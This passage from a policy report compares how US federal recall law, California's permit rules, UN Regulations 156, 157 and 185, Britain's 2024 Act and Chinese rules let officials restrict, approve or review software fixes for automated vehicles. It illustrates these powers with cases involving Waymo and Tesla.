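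## Who may order a behaviour switched off

Companies made most of the restrictions and repairs described so far voluntarily, often after a regulator had begun asking questions. In November 2026, however, California's DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways but left its cars on city streets. NHTSA can press a maker to repair one unsafe behaviour, but it has no quick way to keep cars off one kind of road in the meantime.

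### Federal recalls

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a maker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, tell the owners and remedy it free of charge. The report is due within five working days after the maker decides that the defect affects safety. A single behaviour can be a defect, as Tesla's rolling stops were. The maker designs the remedy and can send it to the cars without NHTSA's approval.

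NHTSA can order a recall but seldom does. To order one, it must investigate, announce an initial decision, hear the maker's reply and make a final decision, which the maker can contest in court. That can take years, so the agency usually shows the maker its evidence and asks for a recall. Most makers agree, partly to avoid the publicity of a formal finding. The recall is then "voluntary" because nobody ordered it, and the maker can still dispute the agency's analysis, as Tesla did twice in 2023. But once the maker has filed the recall, it is legally required to notify owners and provide a remedy.

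The law is weaker on cars already on the road. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), a letter to Waymo, sets out the main prohibition, which bars a maker from selling or delivering a vehicle with a defect it has reported until it has remedied that vehicle. This does not stop owners from driving the cars they have or ignoring an update. It also has little effect on Waymo, which keeps its cars. A federal recall therefore doesn't take a robotaxi off the street, even if the company has no remedy yet.

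In 2014 the Department of Transportation asked Congress to let NHTSA act at once against an imminent hazard, but Congress left that power out of the transport law it passed the following year.

After a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy works. Investigators collect reports of the same behaviour in cars that have the new software, ask the maker for its data and test results, and sometimes test the cars themselves, as when they covered a Tesla's cabin camera. If the remedy is inadequate, the agency can press for another recall. After a hearing, it can also order the maker to take specified action, which is the closest federal law comes to dictating a repair. The cars stay on the road during the query, which can take a long time, as the Autopilot query shows.

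### California's targeted restrictions

California requires a permit for driverless cars, and the DMV can change what the permit allows. The rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 let it limit a fleet's size, location and speed and the weather it drives in, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rule text, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, lists four kinds of restriction for cases that do not call for a full suspension:

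- fewer cars in a given area
- a smaller operating domain, for example by area, type of road or weather
- shorter hours
- a test driver or support employee in each car

The listed restrictions all concern where, when and with whom the cars drive, though the list is not exhaustive. The DMV can keep cars away from lane closures, but it has no express power to change how they respond to cones. It can influence the software mainly through the conditions for lifting a restriction.

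For most reasons, including an "unreasonable risk" of injury, the DMV must give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. A company that asks for a hearing within ten days can have one before the order takes effect. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", it can act immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force meanwhile. The DMV's director or one of its employees conducts the hearing, so the department reviews its own decision.

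To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules set no deadline for that decision and no failure rate the cars must meet. Waymo is now subject to this process.

The main practical difference between an official restriction and a voluntary one is who decides when it ends. Waymo decided for itself when to return to freeways in June, and by October its cars were driving in closed lanes again. The current restriction is official, so the DMV has to agree before it is lifted.

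The law firm Covington's guide *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV a great deal of discretion. A company could reasonably complain that it can't know in advance what evidence will be enough. But a fixed threshold would be hard to write for faults nobody has seen yet, and a company could meet it by choosing easy test routes.

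The rules also let the DMV immediately suspend any car with an open federal recall of its automated driving system, which may discourage early reporting. A company that files a recall before it has a remedy risks losing its whole California service, and it can greatly reduce that risk by repairing the cars first and filing afterwards. Waymo filed its closed-lane recall without a remedy, and its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets, so the DMV does not seem to use this power automatically. It would be better to limit such a suspension to the conditions in which the defect is dangerous.

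Local emergency officials have a narrower power. Since July 2026 they have been able to send a company an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This works well for a fire or a burst water main, but is less useful for a brief traffic break on a freeway, because a car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes.

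Police officers can also issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice doesn't restrict the cars, but it gives the DMV evidence that might justify a restriction.

For privately owned cars, the rules go further than federal law. A maker must not let the automated driving system operate on public roads until the car has the safety and map updates that the maker has tested and released. An owner who ignores an update would lose automated driving but could still drive the car by hand, if it has a steering wheel. This would keep the last few per cent of cars in a recall from driving themselves without the update, but it would also mean more manual driving.

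None of this applies to Tesla's supervised cars, because the permit rules begin at Level 3. The rules may also change. Covington reports that the Teamsters union has promised to sue and that some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

### Approval under United Nations rules

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs approval for a type of vehicle before selling it. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, one country's authority grants the approval and the other member countries generally accept it. The United States and China are not parties to the agreement.

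Under UN Regulation 156, a maker must have a certified system for managing software updates, record which software each car has, and assess whether an update affects anything covered by the car's approval. If it does, the maker needs the approval authority's agreement before sending the update out; otherwise, the maker can document its reasoning and proceed. How quickly an urgent fix can go out therefore depends on how the maker classifies it, and the authority may not check that classification until later.

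The regulation also requires that a car can return to its previous software, or to a safe state, when an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement does not give officials the power to roll back an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly, as a Tesla update did in October 2021.

UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. When the driver has to take over, the system must issue a warning. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the warning began, except in a severe failure, when it can start at once. It then slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car would travel 361 metres during a ten-second warning and another 163 metres while braking at that rate, a total of more than half a kilometre.

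These requirements cover a system that has reached its limits. A maker that had to switch the function off during a drive could use the same sequence, but the car might still stop in a lane of moving traffic.

An authority can withdraw approval from vehicles that no longer conform, but this is broader than needed to stop one unsafe behaviour. If the maker cooperates, the authority can target the behaviour more precisely, as the Dutch authority did when it approved Tesla's smaller speed margin.

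In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 185, the version for countries in the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026), it becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

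Regulation 185 relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring of cars in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach suits learned driving systems, whose faults may appear only after millions of kilometres, but monitoring helps only if someone acts on the findings. The European Commission has proposed that the next phase explicitly link findings to corrective action and a review of the approval, and require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, GlobalAutoRegs reported. The work plan for that phase runs until early 2029.

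### Britain's power to vary an authorisation

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government a more flexible power, at least on paper. An authorisation identifies the car's automated features and where and in what circumstances they may drive it. The government can vary the authorisation as well as suspend or withdraw it, so it could, for example, exclude motorways and leave the rest in place.

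The Act also makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised car drives. The government can send that company a compliance notice requiring it to take specified steps. Such a notice is closer than California's rules to an order to remove one behaviour, although the company's engineers would still have to find a way to do it.

The government has yet to show how this works in practice. In June 2025 it said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026. How urgent updates are handled will depend largely on the detailed regulations that complete the scheme.

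### China's approval of updates

China checks more before an update goes out. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall* describes a February 2025 notice in which the industry ministry and the market regulator tightened control of over-the-air updates. Updates related to autonomous driving now need official approval, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates*. Just Auto reported that some updates that correct safety defects also come under recall procedures, so a maker can't present the repair of a dangerous fault as an ordinary improvement.

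In August 2025, China's market regulator, SAMR, opened a further draft to public comment, according to Ge (2025) in *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. The draft (SAMR, 2025) would ban updates that the maker had not filed with the authorities or had not tested sufficiently, as well as updates that conceal defects. It also covers supervised cars. If a driver lets go of the wheel or falls asleep, the car would have to respond with measures such as warning the driver, slowing down, stopping at the roadside or disabling the assistance.

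Cities add their own rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, summarises the measures that Shanghai brought into force on 30 October 2026. A company running a demonstration service there needs approval from a joint group of city agencies before it updates the software. Less substantial updates during road tests need only paperwork. After a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag, the company must suspend the activity immediately, report within 24 hours and send an analysis within five days.

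That automatic suspension avoids arguments about whether a hazard is imminent, but it can be too broad, because an airbag may go off when a human driver runs into a stationary taxi. It also isn't triggered when a car drives past a row of cones without hitting anybody.

Shanghai also requires one remote safety officer for each car tested or demonstrated without a safety officer on board, though with permission one officer may cover three cars. Even then, a fleet of 800 cars would need 267 officers on duty. That would greatly reduce the risk of a queue like the one during San Francisco's power cut, but paying the officers would use up much of the money saved by not having drivers.

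A national power to stop a system is still a proposal. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, would let authorities order a maker to suspend or prohibit the use of an automated driving system that endangers traffic, and require a recall or repair. The guide's summary includes no intermediate step, such as a ban on one type of road.

China's new safety standard, GB 44721-2026, deals with a failure that an official order could not correct in time. 凤凰网 reported that the draft submitted for approval in June required a car's own system to handle the situation when communication became unstable or remote assistance failed. This is the requirement Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan would have had to meet if they stopped because they lost their connection. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. The standard applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems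 but is not yet in force. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 July 2027.

### Fast fixes and silent repairs

Carmakers have a strong argument for sending out urgent fixes without waiting for permission. Within a week, Tesla corrected almost all the cars with its faulty October 2021 release. A month's review would have left them without emergency braking or exposed to false braking. Mark Rosekind, a former head of NHTSA, acknowledged this advantage in Bloomberg's *Tesla’s After-the-Fact ‘Recall’ of Software Update Upends Old Rules of the Road*, but also asked "who is providing oversight to ensure the effectiveness?"

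In September 2021 Tesla sent out an update to help Autopilot recognise stopped emergency vehicles, weeks after NHTSA began investigating crashes into them. Tesla did not file a recall, and critics called the update a "shadow recall". Without a filing, owners may not learn that their cars had a dangerous fault, and outsiders don't know which date to use when they compare crashes before and after the repair.

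A late filing causes some of the same problems. Waymo released software in November 2024 to stop its cars from hitting chains and gates, and had repaired all 1,212 affected cars by 26 December. It reported the recall on 12 May 2025, 137 days later. The five-day reporting limit did not prevent this gap because it runs from when a company decides, or should have decided, that it has a safety defect. A company can therefore repair a behaviour before deciding whether it is a safety defect.

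The notice to owners can be slower still. Federal rules allow 60 days and require a letter by post. Tesla planned to notify the owners in its October 2021 recall by 28 December, more than six weeks after the last car had its correction. David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, told Bloomberg that only Congress or a new regulation could allow a quicker method. On the day a safety function stops working, a message on the car's screen would be more useful than a letter, which could serve as a permanent record.

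The legal systems differ mainly in what officials check before an update and what they check afterwards:

| Legal system | What officials can target | What happens to an urgent fix |
|---|---|---|
| US federal recall law | One defective behaviour, with a remedy the maker designs | The maker can send it out first and report it afterwards |
| California's permit rules | Roads, areas, hours, weather, speed and fleet size | It needs no prior approval unless it changes the permitted operation |
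| UN Regulation 156 | Updates that affect the car's approval | It needs approval first if it affects what the authority approved |
| Britain's 2024 Act | A feature, where it may drive, and steps the company must take | Detailed regulations will largely decide |
| China's update rules | Updates related to autonomous driving | It needs approval first |

California's rules require prior approval for seven kinds of change, such as a new type of road, a new vehicle model or a top speed more than 15 mph higher. Correcting how cars respond to school buses is not on the list. The list includes any change to the permitted hours, which, read literally, might cover stopping service when children travel to school. But a company can presumably run fewer cars than its permit allows without asking.

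Whether to review a fix before releasing it depends on how much harm the old fault does in the meantime. Suppose the fault causes one dangerous incident every two days and a review takes 14 days. Seven incidents would then happen during the review. Suppose also that one fix in 20 has a serious regression, which would cause 20 incidents before the company withdrew the fix, and that a review catches half of these regressions. The review would prevent only 0.5 incidents on average, so the company should release the fix without waiting for a review.

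If officials first keep the cars away from the situations that cause 95% of the incidents, only 0.35 incidents occur during the same wait, and the review becomes worthwhile. These numbers are invented and leave out the trips that passengers lose. California's rules allow this sequence. Waymo can install a correction for closed lanes as soon as it has one and try it on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. It needs the DMV's agreement only before the cars return to freeways without the specialists.
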